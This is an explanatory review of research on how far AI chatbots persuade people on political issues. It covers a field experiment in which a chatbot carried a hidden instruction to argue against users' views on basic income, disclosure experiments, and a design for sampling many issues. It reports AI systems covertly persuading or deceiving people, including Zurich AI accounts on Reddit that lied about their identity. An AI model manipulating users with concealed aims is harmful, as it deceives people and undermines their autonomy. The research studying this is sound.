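They also estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for a video advertisement. This comparison depends heavily on how much survey effects shrink in the real world. Twelve experts guessed that an advertisement's real effect would be between 1% and 60% of its survey effect, with a median of 14%. The $100 estimate uses the lowest guess, while the chatbot estimates assume no shrinkage. At the median guess, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would be much more expensive.

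### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has people's attention, so it might not need to advertise. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed white genocide in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Insertions like these are easy to notice. Velez and colleagues tested whether subtler ones would change people's minds.

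Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited users by emailing nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, with paid tasks such as planning a trip. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

In the stealth group, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income. For the few who were neutral, the side it argued was chosen at random. The chatbot could do this only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary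 chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation as part of the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

The chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for all three groups, which nearly doubled that share. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never saw a mention. By the time the final survey opened, the chatbot had clearly argued its assigned side in conversations with 44% of the group.

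| Type of persuasion | Effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments, whole stealth group | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Hidden arguments, people they reached | 0.068 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

In the hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden arguments shifted 1% of participants (−1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21% for the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots persuade well once a persuasive conversation begins, but that such conversations are rare in ordinary use.

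The hidden instruction's failure to reach some people explains only part of the tenfold gap, however. Among people who completed the final survey, the instruction raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, its effect on the people it reached was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 SD. If those people had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect across the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the smaller effect on the people reached accounts for a factor of about five.

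The effect may have been smaller partly because the chatbot said less about basic income. The sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one. People may also have had time to forget the arguments. In the 24 hours before the final survey, about a quarter of respondents had a conversation that gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. In that group, the estimated effect on people the arguments reached was 0.14 SD, double the overall figure. But the group was not random, and both estimates are imprecise.

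Concealment does not seem to prevent persuasion. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same chatbot. They gave it a hidden instruction either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and undetectable after nine. This test was not preregistered, but it suggests that a hidden instruction can have a substantial effect when people spend time on the subject.

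### Some issues hardly ever come up

Velez and colleagues also counted how often people discussed other subjects. The last column of the table multiplies their percentages by the stealth group's average of about 65 conversations per person.

| Subject | Share of conversations | Conversations per person in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.04% | 0.03 |
| Immigration | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| War in Iran | 0.7% | 0.5 |
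| Economic problems | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% | 2.9 |

A chatbot that discussed abortion only when people brought it up could have reached at most about 3% of them in eight weeks. Suppose a survey experiment finds that a persuasive conversation moves people by 5 points on both abortion and a jobs policy. If the chatbot reached 3% of its users on abortion and 60% on jobs, the average effects across all users in ordinary use would be 0.15 points on abortion and 3 points on jobs.

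Real-world effects should therefore differ more between issues than survey effects do. Economic problems came up 45 times as often as abortion, and people would have to be far easier to persuade on rarely discussed issues to offset a gap that large. Nothing in the survey evidence suggests that persuasiveness varies that much between issues. A chatbot could also narrow the gap by raising abortion unprompted, though users would be more likely to notice.

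Exposure varies between people too. The chatbot mentioned basic income in an average of 2.2 conversations per person in the stealth group. If those conversations had been spread randomly across the group, about 89% of people would have had at least one. The actual figure was 60%, because some people used the chatbot more or talked about money and work more often. An average effect in ordinary use is therefore likely to be an average over some people who heard the argument several times and many who never heard it.

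The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. In the stealth group, the third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations per person, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger in the top third. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because the experiment could have missed a real difference. If the effect rose in proportion to the number of conversations, it would be about 0.05 SD in the top third and 0.02 SD in the bottom third, and the experiment could not detect a difference that small.

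Exposure also depended on which side the chatbot argued, because arguments for basic income were easier to work in naturally than arguments against it. People averaged 3.0 conversations mentioning basic income when the chatbot argued for it and 1.8 when it argued against it. The estimated effect was also larger for opponents, who heard the case for basic income, than for supporters (0.057 and 0.022 SD). In the open conversation, supporters had moved further. A rough calculation suggests that chance could easily explain the difference between the two stealth estimates. Still, if one side's arguments come up more often in everyday use, the group that moves further in a survey experiment may not be the one that moves further in practice.

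Data from a much more widely used chatbot also show that political conversations are usually uncommon. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in 0.01%. In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, politics was the main subject of only about half a percent of American conversations in April and May, the same share as home furnishing. Counting only the main subject probably explains most of the difference from 5.75%. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

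### One issue, chosen as easy to move

The field experiment tested only one issue, so it can't establish the effect on issues in general, but the small effect is more informative because of how the researchers chose that issue. They wanted one on which few Americans had firm views and which would come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and AI. They also thought that AI companies might have a reason to promote it. If hidden persuasion has little effect on an issue chosen to make persuasion easier, it is less likely to have large effects on most other issues.

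The case for basic income as a good test is stronger on the number of openings than on how easily opinions change. The researchers counted the openings, but they acknowledge that few direct comparisons exist between opinions on basic income and on other policies. Their open conversation moved opinion no further than chatbots in the 2025 comparison of leading models did on immigration and the minimum wage, which are much more familiar issues. The samples and questions differed, so opinion on basic income could still be somewhat easier to change.

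Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. Basic income is not identified with either party, since politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Velez and colleagues also argue that the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change. The argument about polarisation is plausible but uncertain, because in other experiments people responded to arguments that contradicted their party's leader. A prominent election would also give a chatbot more opportunities to persuade people, which could offset some of the resistance.

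A determined company could probably persuade users more than this experiment did. The hidden instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade or feed it biased sources. Participants had used this chatbot for only four weeks and knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion. People who have relied on a chatbot for years may trust it more. But the payments and the added economic topics gave the chatbot more chances to persuade than it would have had in ordinary use.

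More forceful persuasion would also be easier to detect. Even with the restrained instruction, the stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). They did not send detectably fewer messages, but the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay, so the experiment can't show how many customers a company would lose.

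### Who takes part in the experiments

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from adults in Britain and the United States who take surveys for money and talk with the model in English. The Polish election experiment is one of the few exceptions, and most countries and languages remain untested. A model might argue less well in languages where it was trained on less text, and people might respond differently in countries where they trust technology companies or political parties more or less than the British and Americans do.

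Paid samples are less of a problem than they might seem. In *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2016) compared 20 experiments run both on a sample representative of the population and on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Many of the effects were similar. This fits the evidence that different groups often respond to arguments in much the same way. When they do, a sample with the wrong mix of people can still give roughly the right average effect.

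But those experiments predate today's chatbots, and a long conversation depends more on how much effort people put in. Chen and colleagues compared chatbot transcripts from participants recruited through Prolific and through Meta advertisements, and judged the Prolific participants to be more persuadable or more willing to engage. A representative sample wouldn't remove this difference if researchers still paid everyone to talk about politics.

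Velez and colleagues recruited from official voter lists, so they relied less on habitual survey-takers. But fewer than one in 1,000 of the people they emailed enrolled, and those who did were not typical. The table compares all registered voters in the three states with the people assigned to the experiment.

| Characteristic | Registered voters (%) | Participants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 39 | 52 |
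| Republican | 31 | 16 |
| Aged 65 or over | 29 | 20 |
| Voted in 2024 | 72 | 83 |
| Black (Florida only) | 12 | 6 |

The experiment had only about 500 Republicans, divided among three groups, which is too few to show much about whether they respond differently to hidden persuasion. It also left out people who don't use chatbots, because everyone assigned to a group had to have been active on the platform. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots. If the other half are never exposed, the average effect on all adults would be about half the effect on users.

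### How large is the danger?

Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. Simon (2026) takes a similar view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, arguing that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that if survey results carried over to the real world, there should be evidence of it, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive models, but Tadepalli finds none.

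This is a good argument against mass persuasion on the scale of the survey effects, but a weak one against small effects. Even a randomised experiment with 2,566 people in its main comparison could barely distinguish an effect of 0.034 SD from zero. Nobody could spot a shift of that size by watching an election, but Velez and colleagues point out that it could matter in a close one.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI has had much persuasive effect in the real world, but describes an exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, partly by lying about who they were; one posed as a rape victim. The ranking doesn't show how far anyone's opinion moved. People visit that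 forum to hear opposing arguments, so their attention was easier to get than it is elsewhere. The case suggests that AI can persuade people outside paid surveys when they are willing to listen.

People may also consult chatbots about politics more often in future. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more people used Claude during these elections than during any earlier American election. On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in late September. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found a smaller rise in the spring, when the share of political conversations grew by about 20% in states holding primaries, relative to states that voted later.

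Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. But in judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Voters know little about many of these contests, and the Massachusetts experiment found large effects on a ballot measure about an unfamiliar policy. Arguments people hear on the day they vote also have little time to fade. These figures describe opportunities for persuasion and don't indicate that Claude was trying to change anyone's vote.

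The kind of exposure matters as well as the amount. If the chatbot in the field experiment had made its brief remarks to everyone, the average effect would have doubled to about 0.07 SD, still a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Someone who asks for help with a ballot measure starts a conversation about the choice itself. If 5% of voters had conversations as persuasive as the open one, all arguing for the same side, the vote would shift by about 1 percentage point, the same as the estimated effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments on the whole stealth group. Voters who ask for help might be persuaded more than paid participants because they want an answer, or less because they can check it against other sources before they vote.

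## A research design that would test generalisation

Existing experiments have, between them, covered hundreds of issues, tested arguments on both sides and measured how often people meet the arguments in ordinary use. One study could combine these features without being unusually large. For example, researchers could recruit 20,000 participants, about a quarter of the number of responses in the British study, and cover 100 issues.

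### Choosing the issues

Researchers have to define the list of issues before they can estimate the typical effect. The researchers who ran the party-cue experiment took their issues from an archive of poll questions from 2016. Pollsters had written the questions for their own purposes, so nobody had chosen the issues because persuasion would be easy, and another team could rebuild the list from the same search terms. But pollsters mostly ask about what is in the news, so the archive would miss many obscure regulations, which a company might well use a chatbot to argue about.

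The British list of 697 stances covers more issues, but the researchers had more influence over its contents. GPT-4o wrote about half of the candidate stances from which they chose the final list, with equal numbers for each policy area, so transport counts as much as the economy in that part of the list. A model may also tend to write positions that are easy for models to argue for, which would make persuasion look easier than it is on the issues that arise in politics. Comparing the average effect on the stances GPT-4o wrote with the average effect on those from YouGov would help to show whether this happened.

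A reasonable compromise is to collect every policy question from the past few years of polling, add issues from a source that depends less on the news, such as bills before parliament, and group the results by sub-topic. Researchers can then draw 100 sub-topics at random and one question from each, which avoids closely related questions. If the questions came in sets of four, and effects within a set had a correlation of 0.5, 100 questions would give no more information about the typical effect than 40 unrelated ones.

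Researchers also have to draw issues without regard to how easily opinions on them move, because issues chosen for being easy to move can't be used to estimate the typical effect. Studies with other aims can have good reasons to choose such issues. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* used four policies from a set of 56 claims about emerging issues, such as research on climate geoengineering and salaries for college athletes, because people had weak opinions on them. This gave the label the best chance of making a visible difference, so the failure to find one was more convincing.

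### Dividing people among issues

Suppose researchers divide N people equally among J issues and put half the people on each issue in a control group. Each issue then has N/J participants, and the standard error of its effect is 2σy/√(N/J), which corresponds to a variance of 4σy²J/N. Picking the issues at random adds a variance of σψ² to each estimate, as in a single-issue experiment. Averaging J independent estimates divides the total variance by J:

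SE = √((σψ² + 4σy²J/N)/J) = √(σψ²/J + 4σy²/N)

The table uses the party-cue values on the seven-point scale, σψ = 0.18 and σy = 1.87, with 10,000 participants.

| Issues | People per issue | Standard error, typical effect | Standard error, effect on each issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.184 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.045 | 0.264 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.040 | 0.529 |

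Spreading the same people over more issues reduces the error that comes from the choice of issues and leaves the rest of the error in the typical effect unchanged, because the number of issues doesn't appear in 4σy²/N. Most of the gain comes from the first 50 issues, since the standard error would still be 0.037 with unlimited issues. However, the estimates for individual issues become much less precise.

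In a conference talk, *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, Rainey and Clifford (2024) advise researchers who sample topics to recruit about 20% to 50% more respondents in total. The formula gives similar figures for studies of moderate size. For example, a single-issue experiment with 3,000 people has a standard error of 0.068 for its own issue. Estimating the typical effect as precisely would require about 3,500 people spread over 50 issues, or 4,150 spread over 25.

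### Arguing both sides

For each issue, researchers should randomly assign the side the model argues, regardless of what the participant already thinks. Some participants will then hear arguments for a position they already hold. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues had such participants, so they could not isolate the effect of the side argued.

Random assignment to sides also reduces the number of participants needed. Let F, A and C be the average final opinions of people who heard arguments for a policy, arguments against it and no arguments. The effect of arguing for the policy is F − C, and the effect of arguing against it is C − A. The average of the two effects is (F − A)/2. C cancels out, so this average can be estimated without a control group, as in the main analyses of the election experiments.

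The standard deviations already estimated for the British study are 16 points after a persuasive conversation and 8 points in the control group. With these values, an experiment on one issue in which 100 people hear one side and 100 serve as controls has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the second 100 people hear the opposing side instead of serving as controls, the standard error of the average effect is 1.1 points. A one-sided experiment would need about 500 people to match that.

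Researchers need a control group to test whether one side is more persuasive than the other. The difference between the two sides' effects is F + A − 2C, where F, A and C are the average attitudes after a conversation arguing for, a conversation arguing against and a control conversation. With 200 people per issue, researchers could assign 80 to each side and 40 to the control. The average effect on one issue would then have a standard error of 1.3 points. The difference between the sides would have a standard error of 3.6 points, which is too large to be useful for a single issue. Averaged across all 100 issues, that standard error would fall to about 0.4 points if the difference is the same on each.

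The control conversations should also cover various topics. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, they covered fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners, so the results don't depend on how one neutral topic affects people's answers.

### Varying the models and their instructions

If Claude argued about immigration and Grok about housing, nobody could tell whether a difference in persuasion came from the model or the issue. Each conversation should therefore use a randomly chosen model and set of instructions, so that every issue is paired with every model. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised their eight sets of instructions partly because small changes in wording can alter what a model does. Clifford and Rainey mention a broader proposal from outside political science called "radical randomization", in which researchers randomly vary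 many incidental features of an experiment at once.

With five models and 100 issues, each pairing gets only 32 persuasive conversations, too few to measure its effect separately. That would be a serious problem only if the best model changed from issue to issue. In the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, averaged over both sides, Claude shifted the share of people on its side by 3.7 percentage points more than the four-model average on immigration and 2.8 more on the minimum wage. Grok was 3.6 and 3.2 points below the average, and the other two models were within a point of it on both issues. The immigration estimates are imprecise and there are only two issues, but the pattern suggests that researchers can estimate a pairing's effect without much error by adding the model's advantage to the issue's effect. They can't combine the effects of models and instructions this way, because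 the information prompt helped most models but hurt GPT-5.

A handful of models also can't represent language models in general, and models change within months. Researchers should therefore present their results as applying only to the models they name. If later studies include one unchanged model, such as an open-weight model whose files the researchers have kept, they can tell whether a different result comes from newer models or from changes in the issues or the public.

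Models sometimes refuse to argue for a stance. In tests for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, GPT-5.6-terra refused 5 times out of 10 to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". The researchers softened the wording, and the model then agreed every time. That was sensible for their purpose, but editing or dropping the stances a model refuses changes the list of issues. A study of the typical effect would do better to keep the original wording and count refusals as conversations that probably persuaded nobody, since a campaign using the same model would meet the same refusals.

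### Crossing groups with issues

The study should spread members of every group across all the issues in the same proportions. Otherwise, a group that happened to discuss issues on which opinions are easier to change would seem easier to persuade.

With half the persuasive conversations on each side, the standard error of a group's average effect is about 16/√n, where n is the number of members who talked with a persuasive model. A religious minority that makes up 2% of the population would supply 400 of the 20,000 participants, 320 of them in persuasive conversations. The margin of error for its average effect would be about 1.8 points, compared with nearly 8 points in the sample of 1,500 considered earlier. If the researchers recruited 2,000 members of the group, the margin would fall to about 0.8 points.

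These figures describe the group's average over all issues. A group of 400 has only four people per issue, and a group of 2,000 has only 20, so the study could not show that the group is unusually hard to persuade about, say, religious schools. Measuring the effect for one group on one issue would require a separate experiment.

Recruiting extra members of small groups makes the sample unrepresentative, so any estimate for the whole population has to weight each group by its true share. The weighting makes the estimate slightly less precise, but without the extra recruits the researchers would have almost no information about the groups that existing studies miss.

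### The statistical model

In the topic-sampling model that Rainey and Clifford present, each issue has its own average opinion without treatment and its own treatment effect, and the two can be correlated. A negative correlation would be a sign that popular positions leave people less room to move. The larger design needs more terms. For a person in group g who discusses issue j with model m, let T be 1 if the model argues for the policy, −1 if it argues against it and 0 in the control group. The person's final opinion y is then:

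y = αjg + λx + κj|T| + T(δ + ψj + βg + ηm + γjg) + ε

Here x is the person's first answer, λ measures how closely final answers follow first answers, and αjg allows the starting level to differ between issues and groups. The bracket contains the number of points the person moves towards the side the model argues for. It starts with the typical effect δ and adds adjustments for the issue (ψj), the group (βg), the model (ηm) and the combination of issue and group (γjg). The remaining term, κj, accounts for any difference in effect between arguing for a policy and arguing against it. If arguments for a policy move people by 12 points and arguments against it by 6, the average effect is 9 and κj is 3. Researchers can add terms for the instructions, and for instructions combined with models, in the same way.

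Apart from the model adjustments, which the researchers estimate separately for each named model, the adjustments come from bell-shaped distributions, and each distribution has a standard deviation:

| Standard deviation | What it measures | Meaning of a large value |
|---|---|---|
| σψ | Spread of effects between issues | One issue is a poor guide to another |
| σβ | Spread of average effects between groups | Some groups are easier to persuade on most issues |
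| σγ | Extra variation for particular pairs of issue and group | The most persuadable group changes with the issue |
| σε | Differences between individuals that nothing else explains | The study needs more people |

If Coppock is right that everyone moves by about the same amount, σβ and σγ should both be close to zero. The size of σγ also determines whether a result for one group on one issue applies to another issue. If σβ turned out to be large and σγ small, a campaign or regulator could use a few issues to learn which groups are easiest to persuade, and apply the answer to other issues.

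*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) repeats a rule from language research that only a model that treats the materials as random supports conclusions about new materials. Here, the term ψj does this for issues. A model that let only the average opinion vary across issues, as in the petition experiments, would give an interval that applies only to the issues in the study, even if there were a hundred of them.

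With 100 issues, 200 people on each and a true σψ of 3 points, the study could estimate σψ with an interval of about 2.5 to 3.5 points. It could also estimate σγ for large groups. If the gap between two groups of equal size varied between issues with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval for that standard deviation would run from about 1 to 2.6 points.

Rainey and Clifford tested the model on artificial data. When the true spread of effects across topics was 0.25, the model estimated 0.19, with a 90% interval from 0.11 to 0.26. When every topic had exactly the same effect, it estimated a spread of 0.04, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.09. That interval excludes the true value of zero because the spread is a standard deviation, which can't be negative, and the method always puts the lower end of the interval above zero. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence that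 effects differ between issues. Researchers should instead check whether the whole interval lies above a spread large enough to matter.

### Reporting the results and predicting new issues

The results should include the typical effect, the spread and a range for an unstudied issue. In the earlier example, with a typical effect of 9 points and a spread of 3, this design would give an interval of about 8.4 to 9.6 for the typical effect, but the range for a new issue would still be about 3 to 15. Clifford and Rainey also describe a simpler estimate of the typical effect that is unbiased without assuming a bell curve. Reporting it beside the hierarchical estimate would show whether the results depend heavily on that assumption.

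Researchers also have to say which average they mean. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Multisite or Block-Randomized Trials* makes this point about experiments at several sites, where the choice of average affects the conclusion, and issues can be treated like sites. An average that counts every issue equally gives the expected effect for a randomly chosen issue, while one that weights issues by how often people discuss them gives the expected effect for a randomly chosen conversation. If people discuss familiar issues more often and chatbots are less persuasive on them, the second average will be lower.

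Researchers could test the predicted range for new issues by fitting the model to 80 issues, publishing its predictions for the other 20 and only then analysing the data on those 20. The leave-one-issue-out check in the petition experiments did not include such predictions.

Because the measured effects contain noise, the predicted range for each must be slightly wider, about 6.4 points either side of the average. If the model is right, about 19 of the 20 effects should fall inside their ranges, and four or more misses would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But the test is not very sensitive. If the ranges really covered only 80% of issues, four or more misses would occur just 59% of the time. Running the test five times, with a different 20 issues held back each time, would check a prediction for all 100.

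Held-back issues are even more useful for testing explanations. A forecaster who predicts 9 points for every issue would typically be wrong by 3.3 points. If familiarity, starting opinion and the gap between the parties together explained half the real variation, using them would cut the error to 2.5 points. Measurement noise would leave an error of about 1.3 points even with perfect knowledge of each issue. An explanation that fits the first 80 issues well but doesn't reduce the error on the other 20 probably reflects chance patterns.

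Researchers need to keep related issues together when they divide the list into training and test sets. A model fitted to one stance on voter identification can predict another more easily than it can predict a stance on a new subject. Holding back an entire policy area, such as housing, is a harder test and closer to what a regulator needs when a subject suddenly becomes important.

### The disclosure experiment as a worked case

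*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* already uses part of this design. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked with GPT-5.6-terra about one of 60 policy stances. The chatbot always had the same instruction to persuade them with facts and hide that aim. A random third of participants saw no disclosure, another third saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI, and the rest saw that label along with the chatbot's aim, method and instructions.

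| What participants saw | Participants | Average movement towards the stance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

After adjustment for first answers, disclosing the aim and instructions reduced the movement by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). The label alone made a difference of 0.06 points (90% interval −2.0 to 2.1).

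The researchers took four stances from each of 15 policy areas. In each area they chose the most persuasive Labour-leaning stance and the most persuasive Conservative-leaning stance in the earlier British data, then chose the other two mostly by persuasiveness. The chosen stances had shown effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points in that data. This procedure guaranteed variety and included some stances ranked as low as 235th out of 688, but it excluded issues on which chatbots had seemed unpersuasive.

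The finding that disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues comes from a hierarchical model, which pooled information across issues. Each issue had only about eight people in each condition, so a direct estimate for one issue would have a standard error of about 9.5 points. Even if the true reduction were 6.8 points on every issue, roughly 14 of the 60 direct estimates would wrongly show an increase. With so few people per issue, the model pulls the estimates very strongly towards the average, so the 60 reductions are not separate findings.

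If the true reductions varied between issues with a standard deviation of 4 points, disclosure would fail to reduce persuasion on about three of the 60 issues. The pooled estimates would still almost certainly all show a reduction, because their standard deviation would be only about 1.6 points. The result is therefore strong evidence that disclosure reduces persuasion on average, but weak evidence that it does so on every issue. The study could hardly have distinguished a standard deviation of 5 points from no variation in the reduction.

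The planned analysis allowed average opinion to differ between issues but assumed that disclosure had the same effect on every issue. With 60 issues, this assumption has little effect on the precision of the average. If the reductions did vary by 4 points, the standard error would rise only from 1.23 to 1.33. The experiment therefore firmly supports the conclusion that this disclosure makes this chatbot less persuasive on a wide range of issues where it would otherwise persuade people.

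Predicting how much disclosure would reduce the effect on an ordinary issue requires a further assumption, because disclosure may remove about half of any effect or a fixed amount of about 7 points. If a chatbot would otherwise move people by 4 points, halving the effect would leave 2 points, while subtracting 7 would push people about 3 points away from the stance. The researchers found that disclosure reduced movement by 6.2 points on the less persuadable half of their issues and by 7.6 points on the more persuadable half. The uncertainty in the difference is close to 5 points either way, so both rules remain possible. The 12.6 points also can't be used as an estimate of the chatbot's persuasive effect, even on these issues, because nobody had a neutral conversation for comparison.

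The finding that the AI label didn't reduce persuasion is more convincing because the study chose issues on which AI could persuade people, as the earlier study of four emerging policies did. The two studies also used different formats and countries, which strengthens the finding. But 98% of the people who saw no label knew that they were talking with an AI, so the label added almost no information. The result may not hold where people can't tell, such as on social media.

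Drawing the four stances in each area at random would have kept the variety and supported a conclusion about the whole pool. It would also have required more participants. If the average movement had been 9 points, and disclosure still halved it, the researchers would have needed about twice as many people to detect the reduction equally well.

### Objections to sampling issues

There is no agreed population of political issues, so Chigney's complaint about the 2016 archive applies to every list of issues. Clifford and Rainey note that researchers can also treat the effect on an issue as one outcome of a random process, without drawing issues from a list. But the claim about new issues then depends entirely on the assumption that they resemble those already studied.

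The objection is right that no single number describes persuasion on "issues in general". Single-issue experiments have the same problem, because their readers still generalise to a population that nobody has defined. Researchers can measure how much the choice of list matters by taking 50 issues from a polling archive and 50 from a list like the British one. They could then estimate the difference between the two typical effects to within about 1.3 points. A small difference would make the choice of list much less important, while a large one would show that the typical effect depends on which list is used.

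A more practical worry is that building many versions of experimental materials is slow and expensive, especially with pictures or video, as *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) points out. Giving each person several versions can cause fatigue and order effects, while giving each version to different people requires more participants. Chatbot experiments avoid most of the expense of building materials. In the disclosure experiment, the instructions had a slot for the stance, and the three opinion questions, such as whether the policy would have good consequences, worked for every policy. The main extra work was checking that the model would argue each stance.

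Researchers could save more by having each participant discuss two or three issues. Noels and colleagues report that most experiments give each person only one persuasive treatment, so that one treatment doesn't influence responses to the next. That influence may be modest for a second conversation. In the first British study, GPT-4o was about as persuasive in people's second conversation as in their first, although the two conversations used different lists of issues. Randomising the order of the issues would allow a proper check of whether the first conversation affects the second.

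Replacing participants with language models playing people would be cheaper. The same paper on AI personas tested this method against 133 published findings. When the researchers changed how the simulated participants had supposedly been recruited, some results changed too. That could mean the original findings were fragile, or only that the simulation was fragile. Simulated answers could help researchers choose which features of issues to study, but they can't establish how much real people's views change.

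The ethical objection is harder to answer. The design would try to change the opinions of 16,000 people about real political questions, and in the British study about 40% of the effect remained a month later. If the models averaged 5.6 claims per conversation and 19% were inaccurate, as in that study, they would also give participants roughly 17,000 inaccurate claims in total.

Using more issues doesn't increase the number of people persuaded, and it means that fewer are influenced on each issue. An experiment that argues one side of a ballot measure to 10,000 voters could conceivably affect a close result, but one that argues each side of 100 issues to 80 people could not, and the effects of the two sides would roughly cancel out. Researchers can also avoid collecting data near elections and exclude issues on which false claims could endanger someone's health, provided they report which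 ones they excluded.

Consent is the most difficult part, because the disclosure experiment shows that telling people about the chatbot's purpose roughly halves the effect. Fully informed participants would therefore give a poor estimate of how much chatbots persuade people who don't know their purpose. Existing studies compromise on full disclosure. In the disclosure experiment, which an ethics board reviewed, participants consented and the researchers explained at the end that the chatbot had been told to persuade them. A study of 100 issues could ask people beforehand to accept that some details will stay hidden until the end. Afterwards, it could show them the best arguments for the other side and correct the false claims they heard. Researchers would need to test whether these steps work, since they may not undo all of the persuasion.

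### Measuring exposure in ordinary use

The design so far measures what happens when people have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues question how far people would keep up demanding political discussions outside a survey. To estimate real-world effects, researchers also need to know what share of chatbot users would encounter arguments about each issue on the list.

Researchers could ask a sample of users for permission to analyse their ordinary conversations, then use a model to count how often each issue on the list comes up and have people check some of its classifications. Rare issues need a large sample. If abortion comes up in 0.04% of conversations, as in the field experiment, 250,000 conversations would contain about 100 on the subject, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 20%.

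The study has to multiply exposure by persuasive effect for each issue before averaging across issues. Suppose that 40% of users discuss each of half the issues with a model and their views move by 4 points, while 5% discuss each of the other issues and their views move by 14 points. The average effects across all users are 1.6 and 0.7 points, or 1.15 overall. Multiplying the average exposure (22.5%) by the average persuasive effect (9 points) would give 2.0, about 1.8 times the correct answer, because people's views move least on the issues they discuss most.

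Even the correct calculation would probably overestimate the effect, because brief remarks in everyday conversations persuaded people much less than a full conversation did. A smaller field experiment could measure this difference on more than one issue. Each consenting user would be randomly assigned one of 20 issues, and their chatbot would argue about it whenever it was relevant to the conversation. All users would give their opinions on all 20 issues, so the people assigned to the other 19 would act as the control group for each issue. This would roughly halve the standard error of the average effect compared with a one-issue experiment that split the same number of people equally between treatment and control, as long as arguments about one issue don't change opinions on the others.

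Some participants should also be free to ignore the subject or leave at once. In the disclosure experiment, everyone had to complete two rounds, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning makes people avoid the chatbot. If researchers measured the opinions of everyone they offered a conversation, including those who declined, the estimate would reflect both how many people engage and how much their opinions change.
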